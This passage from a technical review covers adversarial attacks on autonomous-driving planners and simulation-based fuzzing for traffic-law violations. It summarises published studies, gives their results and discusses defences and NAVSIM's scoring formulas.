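The attack changes every input by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the error. If a planner has 97 inputs and each moves the end of the trajectory by 0.4 m per unit, changing one input by 0.05 moves the end by 2 cm, but changing all 97 by 0.05, each in the harmful direction, moves it by 1.94 m.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

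s⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = clip( s⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇L), s − ε, s + ε )

The "clip" moves any number outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. PGD usually does more damage than FGSM with the same budget because it can change direction as the error grows. FGSM takes all its directions from the original input, where the planner's error may be only a few centimetres and the gradient is a poor guide to the worst error the budget allows.

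A black-box attacker has no access to gradients and has to try many inputs instead, much as testers do when they use a rule checker to search for difficult scenarios.

### The Ingolstadt study

In May 2026, Mohan and colleagues published a test of both attacks on a real car, an Audi Q8 with a laser scanner, six cameras and satellite positioning. They trained three models on recordings from intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany, and ran them on the car at three intersections. The models received live data, but their trajectories did not control the steering or brakes, so the test was open-loop.

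The models' input, or state, consists of 97 numbers:

- 4 for the car's own motion: speed, acceleration, yaw rate and heading
- 3 for the lane: the car's distance from the centreline, its angle to the lane and the lane's curvature
- 80 for the ten nearest road users within 60 m, with eight numbers each, such as relative position, speed and size
- 10 flags that show which of the ten slots contain a real road user

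The output is a trajectory of 20 steps, each with a forward and a sideways displacement, a heading change and a speed. The first model is a plain network with two hidden layers that learns by imitation. The second is a transformer, which treats each road user as a separate unit and learns how much weight to give each one. The third has the same structure as the first but trains against a second network, which tries to distinguish its trajectories from human ones. (Researchers call this adversarial imitation, though no attacker is involved.)

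Both attacks could change each of the 97 numbers by up to 0.05. PGD took ten steps of 0.01. Without an attack, every model's average and final displacement errors were below 0.09 m. Final errors under attack, in metres, were much larger:

| Model | Intersection 1, FGSM / PGD | Intersection 2, FGSM / PGD | Intersection 3, FGSM / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.90 / 5.30 | 1.92 / 7.99 | 1.90 / 5.88 |
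| Transformer | 1.89 / 6.80 | 1.93 / 5.36 | 1.91 / 6.81 |
| Adversarial imitation | 1.92 / 5.85 | 2.95 / 7.97 | 1.92 / 5.27 |

Mohan and colleagues conclude that accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't indicate robustness, and the table supports this. The table gives less support to their claim that PGD affects the plain network most. That network's final error is the largest only at the second intersection, where it is 2 cm larger than the adversarial-imitation model's, and it is the smallest at the first. Each model does best under PGD at one of the three intersections, so the results don't show that any model is more robust than the others.

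The low errors without an attack are also less impressive than they look, because a car's speed, acceleration and yaw rate largely determine where it will be over a short horizon. The state contains no traffic lights or signs, so none of these models could have learned to obey a signal, except indirectly through the motion of other cars.

### How smooth the failures were

Mohan and colleagues write that "adversarial trajectories often remain kinematically smooth while being semantically incorrect". They say such trajectories may satisfy motion limits and still leave the lane or break the rules of the intersection. This is the clearest description of a smooth violation in the attack literature, but it is based on visual inspection of plots of the worst failures. The paper reports no jerk, acceleration or comfort score, and it doesn't count how many trajectories broke a rule. It also lists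 "excessive curvature" as a typical failure, and a kinematic test can catch a path that bends too sharply.

The published errors allow a rough check, though the figures that follow are estimates and not results from the study. The recordings have ten samples a second, so 20 steps probably last 2 s. A constant extra acceleration a moves the car ½at² away from its original path, so a final error of d metres requires a = 2d/t²:

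| Final error | Constant extra acceleration over 2 s |
|---|---|
| 1.9 m | 0.95 m/s² |
| 3.0 m | 1.5 m/s² |
| 5.3 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| 8.0 m | 4.0 m/s² |

A typical FGSM failure would therefore stay within nuPlan's comfort limits in any direction. An 8 m failure would exceed the forward limit of 2.40 m/s², and also the lateral limit of 4.89 m/s² if the car already had a lateral acceleration of 1 m/s² from turning. So mild failures are more likely to pass a comfort test than severe ones, which the paper plots.

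The average errors complicate this estimate. If the deviation came from constant acceleration, the average error over the 20 steps would be 36 percent of the final error. In the study it is between 49 and 62 percent, closer to the 53 percent expected if the altered plans moved away from the original path at a steady speed. The altered plans must therefore have diverged early.

A plan that deviates at a steady 0.95 m/s is 1.9 m off after 2 s and needs no extra acceleration within the plan itself. But the car was not moving that way a moment earlier, and gaining 0.95 m/s within a tenth of a second takes 9.5 m/s². A comfort test of the plan alone could pass it, but a test that joins the plan to the car's recent motion, as NAVSIM's History Comfort does, might fail it. The result would depend on how much the controller and the smoothing filter reduce that acceleration.

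The displacement errors don't establish rule violations either. A sideways error of 1.9 m would put the car from the earlier lane examples 1.05 m over the line, but the same error along the lane would break no lane rule. The state already includes the distance from the centreline, so a lane check on the altered trajectories would have been easy to add.

### What a budget of 0.05 allows

The attack applies the same budget to every input in its raw units. A budget of 0.05 allows a distance to change by 5 cm, which is within ordinary sensor error, and an angle to change by 0.05 radians, or almost 3 degrees.

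For curvature, it is 0.05 per metre, which turns a straight lane into a bend of 20 m radius. A car that followed this false bend at 5 m/s would be about 2.5 m from the straight path after 2 s, but its lateral acceleration would be only 1.25 m/s². At 10 m/s, its lateral acceleration would be 5 m/s² and it would be almost 10 m from the straight path after the same time, which is further than the largest error in the study.

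Some of the measured error may therefore come from models that correctly followed a false lane. Those violations would still be smooth, but they would result from reliance on the map rather than from an oversensitive network. The study can't separate these two causes because the attack changed all 97 numbers at once. Mohan and colleagues list attacks on single groups of inputs as future work.

The flags are normally 0 or 1, but the attack can set them to 0.05 or 0.95, values that never occur in real data. A simple input check would detect this, so a realistic attacker would have to leave the flags unchanged.

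### Attacks on camera images

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) provide the comfort measurements that the Ingolstadt study lacks. They attacked four planners on NAVSIM, each of which scores a fixed set of candidate trajectories and outputs the best one. DiffusionDrive starts from a small set of typical trajectories and refines them, while the three GTRS planners choose from lists of 4,096 to 16,384 trajectories.

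The attack uses 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on the front camera image. No pixel may change by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels, so the altered image looks almost the same to a person. The attacker doesn't need to know the correct trajectory. The objective has three terms, which reward driving forward regardless of traffic, moving sideways, and braking abruptly.

The table gives the percentage of scenes with each failure, before and after the attack. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

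| Planner | Left the road | Drove the wrong way | Failed the comfort test | Left the road and passed the comfort test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 2.0 → 32.0 | 2.2 → 22.6 | 0.0 → 3.8 | at least 28.2 |
| GTRS-DP | 3.5 → 60.4 | 0.6 → 42.2 | 0.9 → 18.9 | at least 41.5 |
| GTRS-Aug | 0.4 → 47.9 | 0.3 → 33.7 | 0.8 → 8.2 | at least 39.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | 1.0 → 10.5 | 0.3 → 4.1 | 0.9 → 43.3 | unknown |

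DiffusionDrive left the road in 32.0 percent of scenes and failed the comfort test in 3.8 percent. Assuming the rates cover the same scenes, at least 28.2 percent of its trajectories left the road but passed the comfort test, because no more than 3.8 percent could have left the road and failed. Almost nine in ten of its off-road trajectories therefore passed. By the same reasoning, at least 18.8 percent of its trajectories went the wrong way and passed.

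This is much stronger evidence than a remark about plots, and it comes from an attack designed partly to cause discomfort. An attacker who wanted smooth violations could leave out the braking term. When Bouzidi and colleagues removed it in tests on a smaller set of scenes, DiffusionDrive still left the road in 36.7 percent of them, compared with 40.5 percent under the full attack. Without the sideways term, the rate fell to 3.8 percent.

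However, NAVSIM's comfort test is lenient, for the reasons given earlier, and some of the trajectories that passed might have failed a stricter one.

GTRS-Dense shows the opposite pattern, with many uncomfortable trajectories and fewer that left the road. It has a separate score for staying on the road, which may have helped it keep rejecting off-road candidates while the braking term took effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because GTRS-Aug has such a score too and left the road in almost half the scenes. A comfort test would at least flag many of the attacked scenes for a planner like GTRS-Dense.

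The practical threat is smaller than these figures suggest, because the attacker needs the planner's weights and control of the camera feed. Each altered image also took one to two seconds to compute on an ordinary graphics card, which is too slow to keep up with a planner that produces several trajectories a second.

Bouzidi and colleagues also tried a more realistic attack, inserting a single fixed patch into the images so that it appeared on nearby vehicles. DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 1.3 to 13.6 percent, but the planner left the road and drove the wrong way slightly less often. The patch was simulated, and a printed one would have to work under real lighting and at real distances.

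### Attacks through another car's motion

Prediction software uses other cars' movements over the past few seconds to estimate where they will go. An attacker can exploit this by driving in a slightly unusual way. A real car must be able to drive the attacker's path, so the attack has motion limits built in.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They let the attacking car deviate from a normal path by at most 1 m, roughly what a car can do without leaving its lane. They also kept its speed, acceleration and jerk within three standard deviations of the average in the recorded data. On average, the attack raised the predictions' average displacement error by 167 percent. The predicted path shifted by more than half a lane width in 62 percent of attacks, and in 27 percent when the deviation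 limit was only 0.2 m. Black-box attacks worked about as well as white-box ones, so an attacker may not need the model's weights.

In one example, a car drives straight beside the victim, but the victim's software predicts that it will change lanes. The victim brakes at 12 m/s² to let it in. This is dangerous, but it isn't a smooth violation because the braking is far outside any comfort limit. An unnecessary emergency stop is also a different fault from entering the wrong lane.

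In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point out that recorded positions are a poor basis for motion limits. In nuScenes, where positions are half a second apart, calculated accelerations exceed 20 m/s², about twice what a sports car can reach. When they checked the attack by Zhang and colleagues, 9 to 14 percent of its paths bent more sharply than a car can turn. Their own attack sets the car's acceleration and curvature and computes the path with a bicycle model, so every path is drivable. It also penalises collisions and large departures from the original path. Human judges thought only 4.4 percent of the attacking paths broke a traffic rule.

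The victim fared worse. Cao and colleagues tested two planners in 150 scenes each, first with a single six-second plan and then with a new plan every half second:

| Planner | Left the road, one plan | Left the road, replanning | Collided, one plan | Collided, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising planner | 43 | 23 | 10 | 7 |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0 | 0 | 26 | 12 |

The optimising planner left the road to avoid a car that would not have been in its way. In such a case, the attacker can drive lawfully while the victim breaks the rule. The lane follower never left the road because it is designed to stay in the middle of the lane, but this also prevented it from swerving, so it had more collisions. The optimising planner could presumably have left the road smoothly, but the smoothness constraint applies to the attacking car, and the paper doesn't report how smoothly the victim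 moved.

*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends these attacks to planners that use camera images directly. It generates candidate paths for an attacking car with a network trained on human driving, simulates each path with a bicycle model, and keeps the one that comes closest to causing trouble without hitting anything. A second network then produces realistic video of the scene from six cameras. *Challenger* discards any scene in which the victim would have crashed even on the human driver's original path, so every remaining scene has a safe solution.

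In these scenes, the UniAD planner's average collision rate rose from 0.29 to 3.95 percent, and that of VAD, a similar planner, rose from 0.26 to 7.05 percent. The artificial video accounts for little of the increase, because the rates were only 0.32 and 0.37 percent on artificial versions of the ordinary scenes. Many of the scenes also caused failures in planners other than the one Xu and colleagues had used to select them, at rates between 45 and 85 percent. The tests were open-loop and counted collisions, so they don't show whether the planners also crossed lines or ran signals.

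*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested the same two planners in closed loop. Both scored above 0.8 in normal traffic, but their scores dropped notably when attacking cars appeared. In one example, UniAD's trajectory began to swerve away from the other car but didn't avoid the crash.

### Misleading roads

The shape of the road can also mislead a model. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, bent the roads in recorded scenes into single curves, double curves and ripples, and slowed the cars where necessary so that a human could drive the new road safely. Predictions from LaneGCN, one of the best prediction models of its time, left the road in 1 percent of the original scenes and in 66 percent when each scene was replaced by its worst altered version. A lane-following model that used a bicycle model of the car left the road in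 0 percent of scenes, which shows that the bends were drivable.

An attacker can't rebuild a street, but could corrupt the map that describes it. Bahari and colleagues also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for similar real roads, and LaneGCN's predicted paths left the road on some of those too, so the finding is as much about edge cases as about attacks. The models tested predict the paths of other cars, but a planner trained the same way on data from the same few cities could have the same weakness.

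Changes to the road surface are easier to make. Li and colleagues list a white-box attack from 2021 that uses a patch on the road to mislead automated lane centring, which steers a car along the middle of its lane. Jiao, Liu and colleagues write in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction* that a sideways deviation of 0.3 m is enough to enter the next lane on local roads in the United States. This is less than the 0.85 m in the earlier examples because local lanes can be much narrower.

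A constant lateral acceleration of 0.15 m/s² moves a car 0.3 m sideways in 2 s. That acceleration is about 3 percent of nuPlan's limit, and passengers would hardly notice it. An attack on lane centring therefore needs to cause so little acceleration that a smoothness check would have almost nothing to detect.

### What defences have achieved

Zhang and colleagues noticed that their attacking cars changed acceleration unusually often, and designed defenses based on this. Smoothing the observed paths and adding random disturbances during training reduced prediction error under attack by 26 percent but raised the error in normal traffic by 11 percent. Their detector, which flags a car if its acceleration varies too much, caught 88 percent of attacking cars but wrongly flagged 27 percent of ordinary ones. If one car in a thousand were attacking, the detector would raise about 270 false alarms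 for each attacker.

This detector applies a motion test to the other car, and like other motion tests, it can misclassify driving. Some ordinary drivers also speed up and slow down often, and an attacker who knows about the detector can choose a steadier path, though this may weaken the attack.

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. Cao and colleagues report that this made their prediction model 54 percent more robust. The training worked much less well when the attacks used in it were physically unrealistic. Bahari and colleagues trained LaneGCN on their altered roads, and the share of scenes in which it left the road fell by 30 percent.

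Jiao and colleagues refined the method by making the network explicitly represent a car's manoeuvre as going straight, moving left or moving right. This reduced errors under attack by 26 to 73 percent, depending on the attack and the dataset. On Argoverse 1, a set of recorded drives, the average error under the strongest general attack fell from 5.17 to 3.51 m. That was still twice the error without an attack, which rose from 1.43 to 1.75 m with the new training.

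The papers tested these defences only on prediction error or on leaving the road, not on whether a defended system obeys traffic rules. The defences could help little where lanes are narrow. In the tests by Jiao and colleagues, the smallest average sideways error after training was 0.41 m, more than the 0.3 m that can put a car in the next lane.

Bouzidi and colleagues suggest a safety filter between the planner's scoring and the car's controls. A filter that applied only NAVSIM's comfort limits would have let through at least 28 percent of DiffusionDrive's attacked trajectories even though they left the road. A filter that checks whether the trajectory stays on the road could stop them, unless the attacker has also altered the filter's information about where the road is.

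## How rule violations are found by searching for difficult scenarios

Engineers who test planners search for weaknesses much as a black-box attacker does, but they vary the whole traffic situation and want to fix the failures they find. They use a method that software testers call fuzzing. A search program varies the scenario, a simulator runs the planner in it, and a checker scores the result. The program then keeps the scenarios with the most promising scores, changes them slightly and runs them again.

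The score determines what the search finds. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven search tools. Each had three hours of computing time to make Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, break ten Chinese and American traffic laws.

| Tool | What the search looks for | Laws broken |
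|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | near-collisions | 0 |
| DriveFuzz | collisions and basic faults | 0 |
| AutoFuzz | collisions and leaving the road | 1 |
| LawBreaker | violations of laws written as formulas | 2 |
| ABLE | violations of laws written as formulas | 3 |
| VioHawk | entry into areas that a law puts off limits | 9 |
| SLaFE (their own) | the same, with scenarios shared between similar laws | 10 |

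Four of the ten laws forbid parking on or near a crosswalk, a stop sign or a traffic light. A car can break these laws without hitting anything or braking hard, so a search for collisions or harsh braking can miss these violations.

### Two rounds of mutation

Suppose a planner brakes for red lights at a steady 3 m/s², however close the light is. The car approaches an empty junction at speed v, and a parked lorry hides the red signal until the car is D metres from the stop line. The car needs v²/6 metres to stop, so its margin on the red-light rule is D − v²/6 metres. The search can vary the lorry's position and the car's speed.

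| Round | Scenario | v (m/s) | D (m) | Rule margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | S | 12 | 40 | +16.0 |
| 1 | A | 12 | 34 | +10.0 |
| 1 | B | 13 | 40 | +11.8 |
| 1 | C | 11 | 42 | +21.8 |
| 2 | A1 | 13 | 34 | +5.8 |
| 2 | A2 | 12 | 31 | +7.0 |
| 2 | A3 | 13.5 | 29 | −1.4 |

After the first round, the search keeps scenario A, which has the lowest margin, and creates three variants of it. In variant A3, the car stops 1.4 m past the line. It could have stopped comfortably in time by braking at 3.2 m/s², so the planner is at fault.

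A search for collisions would not have ranked A above C, because no other car is near. A search for harsh braking would not have either, since the car brakes at 3 m/s² in every run.

### How LawBreaker searches

LawBreaker, the 2022 tool by Sun and colleagues whose traffic-light formulas appeared earlier, applies the same principle to real traffic laws, with many more things to vary. It expresses the laws in temporal logic from the driver's point of view. A formula refers to "the traffic light ahead" rather than a light on a particular map, so testers can use it anywhere. Of the 60 relevant rules in China's traffic regulations, the researchers could write 57 as formulas but test only 24. They could not test any of the 12 motorway rules, mostly because the simulator's maps lacked the roads or features the rules apply to.

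The tool then splits each formula into the different ways of breaking it. If the law has the form G( (a ∨ b) ⇒ c ), there are two:

F( a ∧ ¬c ) and F( b ∧ ¬c )

For example, a car violates the yellow-light formula if it has reached the stop line and fails to go on, or if it has room to stop and drives through. Without a separate goal for each kind of violation, a search would tend to keep finding the easiest violation of each law. The 24 laws give 82 such goals.

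Next, LawBreaker generates 20 random scenarios. Each one specifies where the tested car starts, what the other vehicles and pedestrians do, where any obstacles are, the weather and the time of day. Apollo drives through each scenario in a simulator called LGSVL, and the tool calculates how close the drive came to each goal. (It reverses the sign used here, so a value of zero or more means that Apollo broke the law.)

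For each goal not yet reached, the tool keeps the scenario that came closest. Once a scenario reaches a goal, the tool saves that scenario and drops the goal, which leaves more of the search for the others. It produces the next 20 scenarios by making small random changes to the best ones and exchanging parts between them. It never exchanges positions, because that could create impossible scenes. After 20 rounds it has run 420 scenarios.

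Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws, and 173 of the test cases also caused accidents. Other violations caused no accident. In one, the car reached the line as the light turned yellow, hesitated, and crossed on red. In another, it drove fast through heavy rain or fog. Apollo 5.0, which made decisions using hand-written code, broke 12 of the 14 laws. Version 6.0, which used a learned model and drove more aggressively, broke all 14.

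The guided search contributed less than these results suggest. Averaged over three types of scenario and both versions of Apollo, LawBreaker reached about 23 of the 82 goals per run, while random scenarios reached 20. Most of the gain over earlier tools therefore came from checking whether the vehicle obeyed traffic laws.

### Bins, benches and lawful drivers

In those tests Apollo received the true positions of all obstacles, so failures to detect them can't explain the violations. *Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes TrashFuzz, a later tool that tests perception instead. It changes only the type, position and angle of roadside objects such as bins, benches and trees.

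Every layout TrashFuzz tests must satisfy 12 placement rules, taken from Singapore's street and tree-planting guidelines and from the advice of three waste companies. For example, trees must be at least 3 m from lamp posts, and bins must be half a metre apart. Among random layouts, 56 percent of those with one object satisfied all the rules, but only 1.6 percent of those with seven did. TrashFuzz changes one object at a time, measures how much the traffic-rule margin changes, and continues from the change with the largest effect.

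With these restrictions, Apollo 7.0 still broke 15 of the 24 laws. These included every law that LawBreaker had made it break, plus a rule about giving way when turning. In most cases Apollo hesitated, for example when it misidentified a bin as a pedestrian and waited for it to cross. The green-light formula is stricter than the law, so some of these cases may break only the formula.

In a much more serious failure, a few bins along the route overloaded the software that reads traffic lights, which then reported a red light as green. The car would probably have crossed the line smoothly, as in the earlier example of a misread signal.

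*Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, by Song, Ozmen and colleagues, presents ACERO, a tool that searches for manoeuvres an attacking car can use against an autonomous vehicle. The attacking car must obey signals, keep to the correct side of the road, keep a safe distance, avoid crashes and use no more than 60 percent of its throttle, brakes or steering. At each step, ACERO tries several commands for the attacking car, restores the simulation after each one, and keeps the command that most reduces the autonomous vehicle's margin.

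In 7,000 tests, ACERO found 219 successful attacks on openpilot, a driver-assistance system, and 122 on Autoware. In one of the openpilot attacks, the attacking car blocked openpilot's view of a bend for about a second and then turned away. Openpilot drove straight on, over the pavement and into a concrete wall.

The victim left its lane in 101 of the lane-keeping tests but hit something in only 10, so a search for collisions alone would have missed most of the lane departures.

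Guiding ACERO's tests by the margin made them more likely to succeed but much slower. Guided tests succeeded 4.9 percent of the time. The paper reports a rate of 1.4 percent for unguided tests, but its count of 16 successes in 700 tests comes to 2.3 percent. On openpilot, a guided test took 251 seconds and an unguided one about 12, so about 20 unguided tests could run in the time of one guided test. Unguided search might therefore find more attacks per hour, though perhaps fewer kinds.

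### Needless stopping

A search that only looks for dangerous driving can favour a planner that refuses to move. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presents PlanFuzz, which searches for cases where a car stops or gives up a necessary turn for no good reason. Its checker uses "planning invariants", conditions on the surrounding objects under which the planner should stick to its decision. For example, if every box is off the road, the car should keep driving.

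A flaw in Apollo's code shows why this needs its own test. Apollo adds a 0.4 m safety buffer to each obstacle and treats the lane as blocked if less than 2.11 m, the width of the car, remains. Boxes just outside the lane on both sides can reduce the width Apollo counts as free by nearly 0.8 m. Apollo could therefore stop in a lane 2.8 m wide, although the lane is empty and the car would fit with almost 0.7 m to spare.

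A planner's decision to go or stop gives a search little guidance because it doesn't show how close the planner was to deciding otherwise. PlanFuzz computes a finer score from values inside the planner's code. In this example, the score could be the remaining width minus 2.11 m. Unlike LawBreaker and TrashFuzz, however, PlanFuzz requires access to the code.

Wan and colleagues found nine flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. A permanently stopped car is perfectly comfortable and breaks no red-light rule, so developers who use a law-based search to tune a planner should also run a test like Wan and colleagues'.

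### Scenarios written by language models

Writing scenarios and formulas by hand takes time, and several tools now give part of the work to language models. In SLaFE, one model reads the text of a law and describes the moment of violation, and a second converts the description into settings for the simulator. The search then scores each scenario by

|R_D ∩ R_T| / |R_D|

where R_D is the area the car can reach and R_T the area in which its presence would break the law. For a red light, R_T lies beyond the stop line. If the car can reach 200 m² of road and 50 m² of it is beyond the line, the score is 0.25. Adding parked cars that block the lawful part of the road raises the score and pushes the car towards the violation.

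Liu and colleagues report that SLaFE took an average of 5.1 minutes to find a violation of each law, compared with 9.0 for VioHawk. The comparison favours SLaFE because it tests all the laws together and, for each newly broken law, counts only the time since the previous one was broken. Sharing scenarios still seems to help, because without it SLaFE took 8.6 minutes per law and found violations of nine of the ten.

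*PlannerForge* (Gao, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents for the whole testing process. A user might ask for a junction in Munich with light traffic and a turning truck. The agents fetch the roads from OpenStreetMap, add simulated traffic, run a planner and explain the results. Of 200 requests, 193 produced a scenario that the planner could run, compared with 144 for an earlier rule-based generator. The planner also crashed more often, in 20.0 percent of the scenarios compared with 6.1 percent for the earlier generator.

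PlannerForge classifies failures as collisions, timeouts and physically impossible motion. A planner that reached its goal by running a red light at an empty junction would presumably count as successful. PlannerForge also adjusts the planner's cost weights, which raised the success rate from 50.4 to 70.2 percent and cut collisions from 19.0 to 8.4 percent in 400 scenarios. These figures don't measure whether the planner broke traffic rules more or less often after the adjustment. Adding a rule checker would be a modest change, and it would make the tool far more useful for finding violations that don't lead to one of its failure types.

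### Realism

A search can produce absurd scenarios, in which a planner's failure arguably matters little. LawBreaker allows obstacles anywhere on the map, and its paper mentions a meteorite on a crosswalk. Later tools restrict the search. TrashFuzz uses placement rules, and ACERO puts limits on the attacking car. PlannerForge runs its changes to other vehicles through a traffic simulator, and at least 94 percent of its edited scenarios were physically valid, compared with 31 percent for an earlier language-model tool that wrote coordinates directly.

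These restrictions ensure that a scenario is possible but don't show how often it occurs. An arrangement of seven bins that causes a violation may be lawful but very rare. Some of Apollo's failures didn't require an unusual arrangement, though. In the TrashFuzz tests, it reached an average of 7 of the 82 violation goals with no added objects, compared with about 13 with one object and 20 with seven.

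Many of the scenarios companies use are recordings of real drives, which are realistic but hard to alter. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) found AutoFuzz's approach promising, but said their systems couldn't yet change scenarios freely on a large scale.

### Whose fault it was

A search can also produce crashes that no driver could have avoided. This can happen in PlannerForge, because the other vehicles follow fixed paths and don't react to the tested car. If one of them hits the car from behind, that still counts as a collision. *DynNPC* (2024) instead generates the other vehicles' behaviour during the test, to find more violations that the driving system itself causes.

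ACERO makes the attacking car obey the law, which helps, but its constraints cover only a few traffic rules. In one attack, the attacking car begins to cut in, then steers back and brakes, which might well count as careless driving.

Another approach is to check that the tested car could have avoided the failure. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe STRIVE as first changing the traffic to make a planner fail, then searching for a safe path the car could have taken. It accepts the scenario only if it finds one. However, a search over the whole scenario can choose a path on which the car reacts before the danger is visible, which no real driver could do.

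Zeng and colleagues close this gap by specifying which vehicles may react to which others. A language model drafts the scenario in temporal logic, and each clause names the vehicle it may move and the vehicles whose motion it may take into account. The program first plans the attack as if the tested car won't react. It then holds the attack fixed and plans the tested car's response, which may begin only after the attack does. In one example, another car cuts in and the tested car avoids it by braking at 2.8 m/s², well within ordinary comfort limits, so a planner's crash there would be hard to blame on the other driver.

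Even so, there may be a way to avoid the violation that few competent drivers would find in time. Some researchers therefore compare the planner with a reference driver model and count the violation against the planner only if the modeled driver would have done better. The result then depends on how skilled the modeled driver is.

Fault is easier to determine for some rule violations than for others. Another driver can rarely force a car through a red light, but a car may cross a solid line to avoid a crash that someone else caused. SLaFE sets the car's destination so that the route passes through places where the car is likely to break the law. If the destination is in a no-parking zone, a car that parks there has followed its instructions, although a good planner should stop somewhere else.

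### Duplicate findings and simulator errors

Many violations may come from very few faults. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), which introduced AutoFuzz, warns that a search can report many versions of one situation, such as the same scene with an object in a different colour. Song and colleagues grouped their 341 attacks by the attacking car's path and got 28 clusters. They traced 13 to a blocked view, 10 to perception errors and 5 to planning errors. In one planning error, an Autoware setting for slowing down was 0, and changing it to 3 prevented the crash.

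The number of clusters depends on how similar two paths must be to count as the same, and Song and colleagues used different thresholds for different tests. LawBreaker avoids many duplicates by dropping each goal once it is reached, but it can still count one mistake more than once, as with the car that broke two formulas by hesitating at a yellow light and crossing on red. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) includes variety in its score, so its search favours new kinds of violation.

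The simulator can also cause failures, for example by running slowly, so that the planner receives information late and reacts late. In the TrashFuzz tests, Sun and colleagues ran Apollo and the simulator on separate computers, kept the average delay below 0.1 s and repeated each failure at least three times. They accept that these precautions can't rule out every simulator error. Repetition removes random faults, but a delay that occurs in every run will produce the same false violation each time.

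At 13.5 m/s, a delay of 0.1 s lengthens a stop by 1.35 m, which is almost all of the 1.4 m by which the car overshot the line in scenario A3 above. Testers should therefore be more suspicious of a slightly negative margin than of a strongly negative one.

Restoring a simulation to an earlier moment causes similar trouble. When Song and colleagues tried to go back a single step, the driving software still held camera frames from the later moment. They had to restart the simulation and replay every command, which is one reason their guided tests were so slow.

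### When a search finds nothing

In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz found no violations of the ten laws in three hours, while SLaFE made the same version of Apollo break all ten in about 51 minutes. The first two tools found nothing because of their own limits, so their results provide almost no evidence about whether the planner obeys the laws.

Law-based searches can miss violations too. LawBreaker never made Apollo break the rule about giving way when turning, but TrashFuzz did by moving objects that LawBreaker had not moved. In the later comparison, LawBreaker made Apollo break only two laws out of ten, but that was a different set of laws, which included the parking rules. When a search finds no violations, the result applies at most to the rules, scenario changes and software version tested. Sun and colleagues chose Apollo 7.0 for TrashFuzz because it was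 the latest version that ran stably with their simulator, and Liu and colleagues were still testing that version in 2026.

Random testing can put an upper limit on how often a planner breaks rules. If n independent random scenarios produce no violation, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For 420 scenarios the limit is 0.7 percent, so the planner could still break a rule in one scenario out of 140. A guided search doesn't sample scenarios as they occur on the road, so it gives no such limit, and the number of violations it finds can't be used as a violation rate.

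A search that finds no violations is more convincing when the planner's design explains the result. ACERO never got Autoware to enter a forbidden area in 1,000 tests, and Song and colleagues attribute this to Autoware fixing its route before departure. Without such an explanation, testers can at least make the search more systematic. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, break complex scenarios into simple driving operations and test each type in turn. In four open-source driving systems, they found accidents, software failures and rule violations that random simulation would be unlikely to find, because these problems occur only at precise positions and speeds.

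## How much driving benchmarks reveal about rule compliance

A benchmark runs every planner through the same scenes, so unlike an adaptive search, it can be used to compare planners and estimate how often they fail. How much it reveals about rule compliance depends on which traffic rules it checks and how much each one counts towards the total score. NAVSIM has changed both the rules it checks and their weights since 2024.

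### NAVSIM's first score

*NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, defines the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), which gives each four-second plan a value from 0 to 1:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

- **NC, no at-fault collision:** 0 if the car is at fault for hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, ½ if it hits a static object such as a traffic cone, and otherwise 1.
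- **DAC, drivable area compliance:** 0 if any corner of the car leaves the lanes, junctions and parking areas.
- **EP, ego progress:** the distance covered along the route, as a share of what the PDM-Closed planner could cover safely.
- **TTC, time to collision:** 0 if at any moment the car would hit something within 0.9 seconds by holding its speed and heading.
- **C, comfort:** the pass-or-fail test against nuPlan's limits.

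A plan that scores 0 on either of the first two terms gets 0 overall. The other three terms, as Kirby and colleagues put it, "allow compromise between the metrics". The designers consider collisions and leaving the road inadmissible, but treat progress and comfort as matters of degree. They took the weights from PDM-Closed and the 2023 nuPlan competition. Equal weights would have left the top three entries in their own 2024 competition in the same order.

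Staying on the road is the only traffic rule in this formula. Suppose one plan crosses an empty junction on a red light at a steady 50 km/h, and another brakes harder than nuPlan's limit to stop at the line. If both get full marks on the other terms, the plan that runs the light scores 1 and the plan that stops scores 10/12, or 0.83.

Dauner and colleagues tried a traffic-light term but left it out because errors in nuPlan's signal labels often made the human driver appear to run a red light. They also wrote terms for wrong-way driving and speed limits, but excluded them because of technical problems or because the terms made little difference.

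### The extended score

The second version of the benchmark comes from Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. Its extended score (EPDMS) has two more gates and a longer average:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

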